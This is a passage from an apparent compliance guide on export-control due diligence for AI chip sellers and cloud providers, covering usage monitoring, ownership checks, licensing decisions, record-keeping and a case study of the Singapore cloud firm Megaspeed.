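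The guidance also suggests asking whether the customer will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out access. The answer changes what else to check. A distributor that keeps stock needs a warehouse, a sales record and customers of its own, but not 2 megawatts of power.

### What a cloud firm can see

A cloud firm can keep checking after it approves a customer, because it runs the machines. The most useful records do not require it to read the customer's code or data:

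| Record | What it can suggest | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours billed | How much computing power the customer has used | It doesn't show what for |
| Cluster size, meaning the number of chips working together | Whether the customer could be training a large model | Related accounts may look separate |
| Amount and timing of network traffic | Whether the chips are exchanging data with each other or answering outside users | Different jobs can produce similar traffic |
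| Billing details | Who pays, and how fast the account is growing | An intermediary may pay |
| Log-in locations | Where the customer's engineers work | Remote staff and private networks can hide or change the location |

Suppose a tenant says it runs a customer-service chatbot for Indonesian banks on 64 chips. The provider would expect traffic from Indonesia that rises in the morning and falls at night. If the tenant is using 1,000 chips at full power all night, with hardly any outside traffic, it is doing something else, which may or may not be lawful.

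The provider should be more careful about inferring a customer's location from log-ins. An IP address in Shanghai may belong to an engineer on a business trip, and a customer in Shanghai can connect through a server in Singapore. Working hours don't distinguish customers in Shanghai from those in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, because all three cities keep the same time.

What the provider sees also depends on the service. When a provider rents out whole machines, the customer usually controls the operating system, so the provider may not know how busy each chip is. It can still measure power use and the traffic through its own network equipment.

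### Telling training from serving

When a developer trains a large model in the ordinary way, all the chips work in sync. Each processes part of the data, then they combine their results and update the model before starting again. This produces regular bursts of traffic between the machines, often for weeks. The job also periodically saves a copy of the model, which sends a large amount of data to storage.

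Serving a finished model looks different because users' requests arrive irregularly, so the load varies with their habits. One copy of the model may run on a single server or a small group of servers, and the copies don't need to exchange results.

Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably learn to make this distinction, but listed resistance to deliberate evasion as an unsolved problem. Providers would need access to a customer's code and data to learn finer details, such as what kind of data the customer is training on.

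A classifier with 95 percent accuracy, the figure in the cited laboratory study, may be more reliable on a long job than that number suggests. If it takes one reading a day for a month and its mistakes are random, it will almost certainly be right on most days. But if the customer's job is unlike any it was trained on, it may make the same mistake every day.

Changes in how developers train models have made such mistakes more likely. Many recent models learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a large number of answers, software scores them, and the developer's system adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating the answers uses the chips in much the same way as serving does, so this training can look like serving. Running a finished model can also look like training, for example when a company uses one overnight to process millions of documents and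 has few outside users.

Developers can also train models with much less traffic between machines. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, matched ordinary training on a small language model while the groups of chips communicated 500 times less. Developers use such methods for legitimate reasons, including combining distant data centres. A provider that looks only for constant heavy traffic would miss this kind of training.

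A provider can therefore be fairly confident when it finds that a customer is using 1,000 chips instead of 64, but should be much less confident about what the customer is using them for. Under the remote access rule, the number of chips often matters more than their use, since a tenant from a D:5 country cannot avoid the rule by only serving a model.

### When the intended use decides the licence

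Under the remote access rule, the exception for commercial recommender systems means that whether a data centre needs a licence can depend on what its tenant uses the chips for. Suppose two companies headquartered in Shanghai each rent 800 H200s, or about 12.6 million TPP, at separate data centres. One uses them to choose which products to show shoppers, and the other uses them to train a language model. Only the data centre hosting the language model company needs a licence.

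BIS puts the term in single quotation marks, which its regulations generally use for terms with their own definition. A provider should check a description of the actual system against that definition, since a tenant could call almost anything a recommender. For example, an online shop's chatbot recommends products but may run on a general-purpose language model.

Technical readings may not show whether a customer is running a recommender system or a language model. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up records of users and products in very large tables, so they use memory and the network differently from language models. But Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou have built newer recommenders on the same type of neural network that language models use.

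It is easier to make the tenant commit to arrangements that the provider can check. The contract can name the recommender and the shop or app it serves, reserve a fixed group of chips for it, and require notice before the tenant uses them for anything else. The provider can then record normal use for a month or two and ask about large changes. If traffic from the shop stops but the chips stay busy, the tenant needs to explain why.

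Mixed use is harder to assess. A company that spends 70 percent of its monthly chip-hours on recommendations could use every chip for a language model on the remaining days. A monthly average would hide this, and the threshold depends on peak access. Use would be much easier to assess if the company kept separate groups of chips for exempt and other work.

The exception can lapse, because the rule also covers later changes in use. If the Shanghai retailer decides to train a language model on its 800 chips, the data centre needs a licence for the change, even though the customer and the machines are the same.

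### Customers' objections to monitoring

Customers have good reasons to keep even basic usage records private. A jump from 500 chips to 5,000 may reveal that a company is preparing a new model. Some of the largest cloud firms also develop their own AI, so they could use this information to compete with their customers.

In comments on the 2024 proposal, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that most providers it covers would also be subject to the US Stored Communications Act, which protects the privacy of customer records (CDT, 2024). The act restricts what providers may voluntarily give the government, with exceptions that include the customer's consent. It doesn't stop a provider from using its own billing records to check a customer, so the objection is much stronger against routine reports to officials than against internal monitoring. A provider that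 may have to name its customers in a licence application should get their consent in the contract.

Egan and Heim answer the privacy objection by arguing that providers already have usage information, so controls based on the amount of computing power need not reduce privacy. This is convincing for counting chip-hours but less so for working out what a customer is doing, because the provider is then using billing and maintenance records to learn something the customer didn't choose to tell it.

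A provider can reduce the problem by letting only its compliance staff see the results, keeping detailed readings only briefly, and classifying only customers large enough to matter. Heim and colleagues also suggest confidential computing, which uses protected hardware to prove facts about a job without revealing the data. With further development, this might let a customer prove that it is running an approved recommender while keeping the code secret.

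### Site visits and inventory counts

A hardware seller can no longer see the chips after delivery, so it has to ask to inspect them. BIS describes visits to the data centre as a best practice, and says suppliers can instead use certified independent auditors to confirm a site's statements. The seller should put the right to visit in the sales contract and make sure the landlord agrees, because a buyer renting part of a shared building may not be able to let visitors in.

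An inspector can visit the site before delivery to confirm that the building, power supply and cooling exist, and afterwards to confirm that the servers arrived. The seller has each server's serial number in its shipping records, so the inspector can compare those numbers with the labels on the machines. Because a labelled case can be empty, the inspector should also watch an operator switch on selected servers and read the serial numbers of the chips inside through software.

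Heron's 128 servers are few enough to check individually. At a larger site, the inspector can check a random sample. If 20 percent of 2,000 servers are missing, a sample of 20 has about a 99 percent chance of including at least one missing server (1 − 0.8²⁰). If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at finding large diversions than small ones, and it works only if the inspector chooses the servers.

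A count is also only valid for the day of the visit. The owner could move the machines the following week, or bring in machines from another site for the inspection. Short-notice visits make both harder. Between visits, the seller can ask for electricity bills. If all of Heron's servers averaged 80 percent of full power, the site would use about 1,170 megawatt-hours a month. A bill for 350 megawatt-hours would suggest that most of the machines were idle or somewhere else.

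The analyst can also compare a company's imports with its installed machines:

```
machines that should be installed = machines imported or bought locally
                                    − machines returned, resold or scrapped
                                    − spares and machines in transit
```

Import records may be available from customs authorities or commercial data firms, but they often list a value and a broad product category instead of an exact count. Suppose a company imported $180 million of servers in a year. That would buy about 560 servers at $320,000 each, or 450 at $400,000. If the company can show 300, between 150 and 260 are unaccounted for. Some of the money may have gone on ordinary servers, which can come under the same customs code, so the seller should ask for invoices and serial numbers before concluding that anything is missing. A comparison like this is central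 to the allegations about Megaspeed.

A failed count can limit what the seller may do next. Morgan Lewis points out that General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows of an export violation from servicing, financing, storing or otherwise dealing with the goods involved. A seller that learns its servers have gone to China without a licence may therefore need BIS's permission to repair them or help move them.

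Under the January 2026 policy, BIS requires a laboratory test before chips are exported to China. The test confirms what the chips are but cannot show where they are a year later.

### Buyers that look alike

A new cloud company, a start-up working in secret and a front company can all have few employees, a bare website and an order worth many times their past revenue. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised $1 billion in September 2024 with about ten employees, no product and a website with little more than a page of text. CoreWeave, a cloud company, started as a cryptocurrency miner. A seller that rejected every order that didn't fit the buyer's history would have turned both companies away.

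Genuine companies can often provide evidence from people who have something to lose by lying. A secretive start-up can introduce the seller's compliance staff to its investors under a confidentiality agreement. A new cloud company can show deposits from customers and let the seller speak to the engineers designing its data centre. Small front companies, such as those in some prosecuted smuggling cases, may struggle to provide such evidence.

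A well-funded front company may escape detection. If a Chinese group paid for a real 2-megawatt site in Johor, hired local engineers and signed up a few local customers, the company would pass almost every test in Heron's table. The plausibility check is much better at finding buyers that couldn't use the chips themselves than buyers that could but are using them for someone else, so the seller also needs to know who owns and funds the company.

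Honest customers' needs can change quickly too. Suppose the Indonesian chatbot company asks to go from 64 chips to 512 after three months. If its product has become popular, its outside traffic and its own revenue should have grown, and the provider can ask for evidence of both. If neither has grown, the company may be about to train its own model or may be renting the extra chips for another company. A hardware seller can ask the same questions when a buyer places another order. But a buyer that changes how it uses chips it already owns may never need to contact the seller again.

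## Approving, refusing and monitoring a buyer

Once the checks are finished, the provider has to decide whether to supply the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out the basic sequence. A seller looks for red flags, inquires into any it finds, and then reconsiders everything it has learned. It can go ahead if the answers explain the red flags. Otherwise, it should either drop the transaction or send BIS all the relevant information, normally as a licence application.

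| What the checks show | Decision |
|---|---|
| Good evidence supports the ownership, headquarters and use, and no red flag remains | Approve |
| The sale needs no licence today, but a new owner, tenant or use could change that | Approve with conditions |
| A gap or red flag remains that a document could settle | Ask for more and hold the order |
| The buyer meets a licence test, or the seller can't rule one out | Apply for a licence |
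| The buyer won't answer, or has supplied false documents | Refuse |
| The chips are probably part of a past or planned violation | Report, and stop work on them |

If several rows fit, the lowest one applies. Banks have to report suspicious customers to FinCEN, but the BIS guidance lets a seller decline a sale without reporting the buyer. A seller can call BIS's enforcement office about a red flag, using the number in the guidance. A seller that has broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure, which usually reduces the penalty.

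### Two buyers

Tern Ltd, a hypothetical cloud company in Japan, orders 256 Nvidia H200 chips. Its parent is listed in Tokyo and includes Tern in its audited accounts. A Shanghai fund owns 12 percent of the parent and can't appoint directors. Tern's site has enough power to run the chips, and the parent is paying for them.

The order doesn't need a licence under the headquarters test. It comes to about 4 million TPP, so these chips alone can't take Tern over the 12 million threshold for renting to companies from D:5 countries and Macau, but Tern may have other chips. The seller approves the order on condition that Tern states the site's total TPP, reports changes among its large shareholders, and gives notice before renting more than 3 million TPP to companies from those places. If Tern's parent were in Shanghai, the seller would need a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

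Plover Ltd, an invented company in Ireland, orders 512 H200s. Its two founders own 30 and 24 percent. The largest shareholder, with 46 percent, is a Cayman Islands partnership called Crest, whose managers won't identify themselves or their investors. The seller holds the order and asks for the name and headquarters of Crest's general partner, the shareholders' agreement, and the bank record of Crest's payment for its shares. What happens next depends on the reply:

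- If the general partner is a Singapore firm with no special rights over Plover, the seller can approve the order on the same conditions as Tern's.
- If it is a Beijing firm that can appoint most of Plover's board, the seller should treat it as the parent and apply for a licence.
- If Crest still won't answer, the seller refuses the order or submits the whole file to BIS.

The last option may be slow. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks Across Industries* (2026) describes BIS's licensing backlog as the longest in over 30 years.

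Crest's identity matters even if the founders can outvote it, because the shareholders' agreement could give Crest control. Nobody outside Plover has seen that agreement.

If Plover asked a data centre in Ireland to rent it the same 512 chips, the data centre would have more options. The chips total about 8.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold even if Crest is Chinese. The data centre could count Plover as Chinese when adding up its customers, start it on 64 chips with a monthly contract, and end the service if it never gets answers.

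### What counts as knowledge

Several of the export rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge", which includes having "reason to know" or "reason to believe" something, as well as being certain of it. Awareness of a "high probability" also counts, so a seller who is aware that Plover is highly likely to be a front has knowledge of it, even without proof. According to NYU's Compliance and Enforcement blog, the "high probability" wording has been in the export regulations since 1996 and matches the test in US foreign bribery law.

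In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a stricter definition of "knowledge", which would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and judged sellers by what a reasonable person would have known. BIS was still using the older wording in October 2024. A seller that honestly failed to notice a warning therefore has a better defence than it would have had under the proposal. This defence applies only to rules that require knowledge, which the restrictions on selling to firms on the Entity List do not.

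In guidance for banks, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) wrote that certain red flags by themselves "demonstrate a high probability of evasion". Its examples are a customer that refuses to give details such as its ownership, a name that matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list, an address shared with a listed party, and a last-minute change that routes a payment away from a country of concern. The same definition of knowledge applies to chip sellers, so a seller that shipped to Plover after Crest's refusal would be taking a serious risk. An analyst who dismisses a shared address because 3,000 companies use the same registration agent should also record that reason.

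The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbids sellers to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where a product will end up. A policy of avoiding bad news doesn't protect the company, and BIS usually counts it against the company when deciding on a penalty. Leaving the ultimate parent off an order form, or telling analysts to stop after one layer of ownership, could have the same effect.

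It is less clear when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. Export Law Blog criticized a BIS case against the manufacturer Amplifier Research on this point, noting that neither the definition of knowledge nor the rule against acting with it covers the question. BIS's guidance is that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. If an engineer installing Plover's servers hears that they are going on to Shenzhen, BIS could argue that the seller knew, even if the compliance office approved the next order without knowing this. Engineers and sales staff therefore need to know whom to tell when they hear such things.

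The guidance also gives sellers some protection by letting them rely on what a customer tells them, unless there is a red flag or "an express requirement" in the regulations. This probably no longer helps much for advanced chips, because the remote access rule requires robust due diligence on ownership and control.

### Red Flag 29

Under Red Flag 29, part of the suspended Affiliates Rule, a seller that knows a buyer has a restricted owner must determine what percentage of the buyer that owner holds or get any licence that the owner's listing would require. Restricted owners include those on the Entity List or the Military End User List, and unlisted owners that face restrictions because of who owns them.

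Suppose Crest admits that a company on the Entity List is one of its investors but won't say how large that company's stake is. Plover's founders own 54 percent of Plover, so even if the listed company owned all of Crest, it would have no more than 46 percent of Plover. If the founders really own their shares, the 50 percent rule can't apply. But under Red Flag 29 the seller is supposed to find the actual percentage, so a careful seller would record this calculation and ask BIS whether a maximum is enough. If Crest owned 55 percent of Plover, the listed company's share could be as high as 55 percent, and the seller would need a licence.

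If Crest said nothing about its investors, the seller wouldn't know of a listed owner, and the wording of Red Flag 29 wouldn't cover the sale. The sale would be no safer, because the restriction on firms at least half owned by listed parties applies whether or not the seller knows about the ownership, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* explains. The seller would be liable if Crest turned out to be such a firm. WilmerHale's *Beware of Affiliates* (2025) warns that companies that can't determine a foreign party's ownership may be unable to proceed.

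This is hard on buyers from places with closed registers. BIS cited "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data" in some jurisdictions as a reason for more checking, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

Until 10 January 2027, Red Flag 29 is suspended and BIS's older approach applies. BIS treats a listed company's subsidiary as "legally distinct" and doesn't restrict it automatically. But several other rules still apply to such a buyer:

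- The headquarters test and the remote access rule don't depend on whether an owner is listed.
- Red Flag 24, which BIS added in December 2024, covers a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a listed firm. The warning is stronger if the seller used to supply the listed firm with much the same thing.
- OFAC's 50 percent rule still applies to companies owned by people and firms it has blocked.
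- BIS can add a subsidiary to the Entity List by name at any time, as Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* points out.

### When to check again

An approval depends on facts that can change the next day. The contract should require the buyer to report every event in this table except the last, which the provider has to monitor itself.

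| Event | What it could change | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | The ultimate parent, or the total held by listed firms | New owners, the price, and any right to buy the shares back |
| New director or senior manager | Control of the board, or ties to a listed firm | Who appointed them, and their other posts |
| Refinancing or a missed payment | A lender's power over customers, shares or chips | The new terms |
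| Jump in orders or use | Whether the stated business is still plausible, and the TPP total | Power, customers and related accounts |
| New payer or payment route | Who the real buyer is | The payer's owners and the reason for the change |
| New listing or rule | The licence requirement, even if the buyer hasn't changed | The stored ownership chart |

A dishonest buyer won't report a sale of shares to a Chinese parent, so the provider needs other ways to find out. One cheap way to monitor a UK company is to follow it on the national registry, which emails followers whenever the company files something.

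There is no standard interval for routine checks. FinCEN's customer due diligence rule doesn't categorically require even banks to search the news about every customer, either when an account opens or periodically (FinCEN, 2020). A provider could use software to compare all its customers with the restricted-party lists every day. An analyst could review ownership once a year, or every three months for resellers and other high-risk buyers. The provider should also check ownership again before each large shipment.

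If ownership changes at random times, an annual review finds a change six months late on average, and a quarterly review finds it six weeks late. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers that need reviews, and each review takes an hour. Reviewing them all quarterly would take 8,000 hours a year, the work of about five analysts. Reviewing 200 of them quarterly and the rest annually would take 2,600 hours, the work of fewer than two.

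### After delivery and during a rental

A provider that rents out chips can suspend a customer, reduce its capacity or end the contract, and it may have to act quickly. Suppose a Shanghai company buys a tenant that rents 900 H200s in Spain, about 14.2 million TPP. The data centre now needs a licence to continue at that level, and the 90-day allowance covers only services that began before the remote access rule. While it applies for the licence, the data centre could cut the tenant to 700 chips, about 11.1 million TPP, if it has no other customers from D:5 countries or Macau. The contract has to allow the cut, or the tenant could sue.

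A hardware seller can't take the chips back, but it can still refuse further orders, spare parts, repairs and software support. In its guidance for banks, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it doesn't expect them to check every payment for red flags as it happens, but a red flag found afterwards can give a bank knowledge when it next deals with the same customer. A hardware seller likewise makes a new decision about whether to serve the buyer at each repair or reorder.

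Repair requests can also reveal where the chips went. Under Red Flag 22, a seller asked to service a machine has to inquire if it is unclear whether anyone obtained a required licence for it. Red Flag 23 covers machines that someone has altered for a more advanced use. If a server sold to Ireland needs a new power supply in Shenzhen, the seller should find out how the server got there before sending the part. A buyer who claims to have a licence should provide a copy, because BIS doesn't confirm to third parties that a licence exists.

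### What to put in the file

BIS has long required exporters to keep records for five years from the export or from certain later events, such as a known re-export. The remote access rule amends the record-keeping part of the regulations, so providers should check the current text. Since March 2025, OFAC has required records to be kept for ten years. A seller subject to both may find it easier to keep everything for ten years.

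The file should show what the provider knew at the time. A decision record for Plover could be as short as this:

```
Order:      512 H200s for Plover Ltd (Ireland)
Problem:    Crest owns 46%; its managers and investors are unknown
Evidence:   Irish register, checked 2 November 2026
            Questions sent 3 November; Crest refused 30 November
Tests:      Headquarters test: cannot rule out a Chinese parent
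            Affiliates Rule (suspended): Crest alone is below 50%
Decision:   Refused 1 December by the head of compliance
Reopen if:  Crest identifies its general partner
```

Parker Poe advises that in an enforcement case, the records a company made at the time matter as much as the outcome. A well-documented mistake can still be a violation where the law doesn't require knowledge, but the records may help reduce the penalty. The next analyst can also use them instead of asking Plover the same questions again.

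### Sharing information between providers

If Plover went to another seller the day after being refused, that seller would have to start its checks from the beginning. Banks can partly avoid this problem because Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects them from liability when they share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, if they register with FinCEN and follow its conditions. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act / Office of Foreign Assets Control* page lists guidance on using the section to share information about fraud. The section covers financial institutions, so chip sellers and cloud firms can't rely on it.

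Antitrust law leaves compute providers some room to share information about customers. In 1925, the US Supreme Court held that cement makers could exchange details of their contracts with builders to protect themselves from fraud. Some builders had been ordering cement for the same job from several makers, to get more than the job needed at a favourable price. By the same reasoning, two compute providers could probably tell each other that a customer had supplied a forged share register. They would run a much greater legal risk if they agreed that neither would serve the customer, or if they exchanged information about prices and spare capacity.

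Privacy law limits what sellers can share about individuals. A forged register may suggest that a named director committed a crime, and EU data protection law strictly limits the processing of information about criminal offences. Sharing only company names avoids part of the problem, but not when a company is named after its owner.

An independent intermediary could reduce both risks. Each provider would send it the registration number of each customer's ultimate parent and the TPP rented. The intermediary would alert the providers only if the total for one parent passed 12 million. It would have to protect the registration numbers with more than simple scrambling, which anyone could undo by running every company number in a public register through the same process. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so an alert alone wouldn't prove a violation. The providers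 would then need to ask whether the customer had connected their sites.

Shared warnings also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly records a company as a front, the company could lose access to every provider that reads the warning. Cifas, a British non-profit, runs a fraud database for banks and other businesses. Its rules forbid members from refusing someone only because of an entry in the database, and people can challenge entries about them. A system for chip buyers would need similar rules, and should share dated, checkable facts rather than verdicts.

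### Letting a government body do the checks

Alternatively, a government office or an official clearing house could check each buyer once, on behalf of all sellers. The United States already does something like this for guns. Since 1998, licensed dealers have sent buyers' details to the FBI or a state agency, which tells them to proceed, wait or refuse. A refused buyer can ask for the reason and appeal.

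A central office would have two large advantages over private sellers in checking chip buyers. It could use intelligence, customs data and past licence applications that sellers can't see, and it could apply one definition of "ultimate parent". It could also save work by checking each buyer only once. If 10,000 buyers each approached three sellers, and each seller spent four hours on each check, the checks would take 120,000 hours, or about 75 analysts working for a year. A central office could do the work with about 25.

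The main objection is that BIS already struggles to process licence applications. If the office were slow, it would delay every sale, not just the doubtful ones. Sellers might also stop looking for warning signs once a buyer had official clearance, although they are the ones who notice that a site has too little power or that a tenant's use has changed. Foreign buyers may not want to give the US government their shareholders' agreements, and some could turn to suppliers outside its reach.

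A narrower service looks more practical. The office could confirm a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent for a fixed period, while sellers remained responsible for checking the buyer's funding, the plausibility of the purchase and how the computing power is used. Congress or BIS would have to decide whether to protect sellers who relied on a wrong answer. Without that protection, cautious sellers would repeat the checks. BIS already shares some information with companies. After a bank reports a suspicious transaction, BIS may send it further information about the violation, and BIS has written to individual exporters naming parties that pose a risk of diversion.

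### Legitimate buyers who are turned away

Sellers have a financial reason to refuse too many buyers. Suppose a seller expects to make $1 million on a $10 million order. The maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, or $20 million. If the seller assumed that BIS would detect every violation and impose the maximum, refusing would make financial sense once the chance of a violation passed 1 in 21. At that level, it would turn away 20 genuine buyers for each bad one. In practice, BIS misses some violations and often imposes less than the maximum, but the seller also has to consider the risk of criminal charges and damage to its reputation.

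Companies with Chinese owners, managers or founders will bear much of this. The law distinguishes between companies by where they are headquartered, but that doesn't justify refusing a buyer because of a director's passport. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US Justice Department claim that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens in hiring. A provider can check for such discrimination by comparing how often it refuses buyers with similar ownership evidence but directors of different nationalities.

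Small firms face a different problem, because the cost of a check doesn't shrink with the order. If certified documents, translations and legal advice cost a buyer $3,000, that is trivial on a $41 million order but 10 percent of a $30,000 rental. A sensible threshold can address this by exempting the smallest tenants. In the illustrative system described earlier, a tenant has to declare its parent company only above 1 million TPP, or about 63 H100s, which would cost roughly $1.7 million a year at $3 per chip-hour.

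This reply doesn't help small hardware buyers, since the headquarters test has no minimum. For a Malaysian start-up that wants one eight-chip server, the licence may be a bigger problem than the paperwork. Waiting six months for it could cost the start-up about $105,000 in rental income, assuming it could have kept all eight chips rented at $3 an hour each. A seller can't remove the licence requirement, but it can tell the buyer on the first day which documents to provide and accept the same ones for later orders.

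A buyer refused by a private seller usually has nowhere to appeal, whereas a company on the government's Entity List can ask to be removed, and the Affiliates Rule lets an unlisted affiliate request a modification. Sellers argue that nobody has a right to buy their chips, which is largely correct in law as long as the seller doesn't discriminate. They also argue that giving reasons would teach evaders what to hide, and that a refused buyer can go elsewhere. This last argument is weaker when several sellers use the same screening database, because they will all see the same error about the buyer.

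The strongest objection to explaining a refusal is that it teaches evaders, but this applies more to how the seller detected a problem than to what the problem is. Plover already knows that Crest won't identify itself, so the seller reveals nothing new by giving that as the reason. US law bars banks from telling customers that they have been reported as suspicious, but no similar general ban stops a chip seller from explaining a refusal. The seller could state which fact it couldn't verify, accept new evidence for 30 days, and have someone uninvolved in the first decision review the file. If an investigator has asked for secrecy, the seller can leave out the reason and still allow the review.

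## The Megaspeed case, check by check

Megaspeed International is a cloud company in Singapore that became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware less than three years after it split from a Chinese gaming firm. US officials have been looking into whether Megaspeed sent chips to China without a licence and whether it is in practice a Chinese company, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), which relays Bloomberg reporting. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and no charges against it were public by late November 2026.

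Most of the orders arrived between June 2024 and the middle of 2025, so a supplier should be judged on what it could have found then. Much of what is now public is a poor guide to what a compliance department could have known, because reporters later visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people, and US agents have powers that no seller has.

### From 7Road to the Entity List

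In *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, Liang (2026) summarises the company's early history for The Straits Times from Singapore's company register. Thairath Online relays Bloomberg's account of the share sales, the Nvidia partnership and the imports. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) covers the shipments and the first inspection. The Department of Justice (2026) describes the later official steps in a joint statement with the Commerce Department.

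| Date | Event | Who could have known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | A company called 7Road International is incorporated in Singapore | Anyone who bought the register entry |
| March 2023 | It becomes Megaspeed and passes to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company; Alice Huang (Huang Le) becomes managing director | Anyone who bought the register entry |
| November 2023 | Swiftdata, a new Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong, buys it; four days later it reportedly becomes an Nvidia cloud partner | The register shows the sale, and Nvidia knew of the partnership |
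| End of 2023 | It reportedly has $5.7 million in cash | A supplier that asked for accounts |
| June 2024 to June 2025 | Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, receives more than 200 shipments worth nearly $2 billion | The seller at once; users of trade databases later |
| September 2024 | A BIS official finds Nvidia products still in boxes at its Malaysian data centre | US officials, who later told Nvidia of their concerns |
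| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officials inspect the company | Nvidia and the officials |
| November 2025 | Total imports reach at least $4.6 billion, or about 136,000 chips | Users of customs data |
| 17 and 23 November 2026 | The two US departments describe their investigation; BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List | Everyone |

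### The ultimate parent

On paper, Megaspeed stopped having a Chinese parent in March 2023:

```
Until March 2023       March to November 2023      From November 2023

7Road (China)          Alice Huang                 Tan Yong Pong
   |                      |                           |
   v                      v                           v
7Road International    Huang Le Limited            Swiftdata
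(Singapore)            (British Virgin Islands)    (Singapore)
                          |                           |
                          v                           v
                       Megaspeed (Singapore)       Megaspeed (Singapore)

|

v

Speedmatrix (Malaysia,

set up in early 2024)
```

Nvidia's compliance team reached the same conclusion. A spokesman told The New York Times that a company from outside China owned and ran all of Megaspeed, and that none of the shareholders were Chinese. This appears to describe the share register correctly.

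The headquarters test took effect on 17 November 2023, and the second sale came that same month. Huang Le Limited might have been hard to place under the test, because a British Virgin Islands company run by a Chinese citizen could have had its real headquarters in China. A Singapore company with a Singaporean owner removed that doubt, at least on paper. The timing may be a coincidence, but a supplier could have seen it on the register and asked why the shares had changed hands twice in eight months, at what price, and whether anyone had a right to buy them back.

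A supplier could also have asked where Megaspeed's managers worked. According to The New York Times, business records and Tan's social media account placed him in Shanghai. In 2025 a human resources manager at the Singapore office told the newspaper that most of the firm's directors were based in China and seldom visited. If Megaspeed's managers ran it from Shanghai, BIS could argue that its headquarters was in China, whatever its registered address. Tan's account was a possible lead in 2024, but the human resources manager's remarks were not yet available, and a supplier visiting the office might not have heard them.

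### What the registers showed, and what C4ADS added

An inexpensive search of the Singapore register in early 2024 would have shown Megaspeed's old name, its successive owners and its sole director. But a check for companies set up after October 2022 would not have flagged it, because the legal entity dated from 2015, even though its name, owner and line of work had all changed in 2023.

Tracing the old name leads to 7Road, whose owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times. The newspaper used records from two commercial databases, WireScreen and Sayari, and analysis by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. A large supplier could have subscribed to similar databases. But those records concern a former owner, which no longer controls the company if the sale was genuine.

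C4ADS (2026) returned to the company in September, in a study that combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. It found that Megaspeed has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners that may have ties to" China. The cautious wording suits the corporate data, which is the part that bears on ownership. Corporate records can connect an owner to earlier employers, investors and sister companies, but not reveal a private nominee agreement that would turn a tie into ownership. Ganguly (2026), in *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, also worked from corporate records and described the link to Chinese state investment as "historical".

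CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls Alice Huang Megaspeed's controlling shareholder, but the register lists Swiftdata as the only shareholder. CNA may be relying on an out-of-date record, or on a suspicion that Tan is her nominee. Singapore's register of nominee shareholders did not yet exist in 2024, so it could not have helped a check made that year.

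### The directors

Alice Huang left the board in November 2023, but the Department of Justice describes her as the chief executive whom agents interviewed in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left the company on 30 August 2025. She therefore seems to have stayed with the company for 21 months after the register stopped listing her as a director, and she was running it for at least part of that time.

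This was visible without an investigation. Nvidia executives met her at an industry gathering in Taipei in June 2024, a few weeks before the large shipments began. A supplier that compared its contacts with the register would have found that the person negotiating for Megaspeed held no office in the company, and that the only person who did was absent. This could have been innocent, since chief executives don't have to be directors, but it would still have been reasonable to ask who had authority to sign, and why the founder had sold a company that was about to buy $2 billion of equipment.

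Her career was another lead. The New York Times found that, before Megaspeed, she was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road and had ties to state-backed firms.

In October 2025, The Straits Times reported that Tan, then 54, had started his first two businesses in 1996. Most of his companies had since closed, and he was linked to three live ones, including Megaspeed. Plenty of honest entrepreneurs have a similar record, but it doesn't explain how he came to own a company with billions of dollars of chips, so a supplier should have asked him where the money came from. The supplier might have learned something just by trying to contact him, because staff at the accounting firm whose address his holding company used told reporters they didn't know how to reach him.

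Filings for Megaspeed's American and Australian affiliates, both dating from 2024, name Kai Kang, 29, as the only officer and give a shop in a small Australian town as his home address. EconoTimes reported this in *Megaspeed Filings List Australian Newsagent as Kai Kang's Home Address* (2026), citing Reuters. The filings were public, but a seller shipping to Malaysia had little reason to look up affiliates in Delaware and Australia.

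Before November 2026, list screening would have found no match for Megaspeed or its subsidiaries, because BIS had not yet listed any of them. Kurunç (2026), in *Megaspeed Executives Had Contact With China's Spy Agency, NYT Says*, relays a December report that several current and former executives had been in touch with China's Ministry of State Security. A private seller couldn't have found these allegations either, because they come from US intelligence, which it can't search.

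### The source of the money

Speedmatrix bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in its first three months of large orders, which began in late June 2024, roughly 175 times the cash Megaspeed reportedly had at the end of 2023. A single shipment on 27 June, worth $25.4 million, was more than four times that cash.

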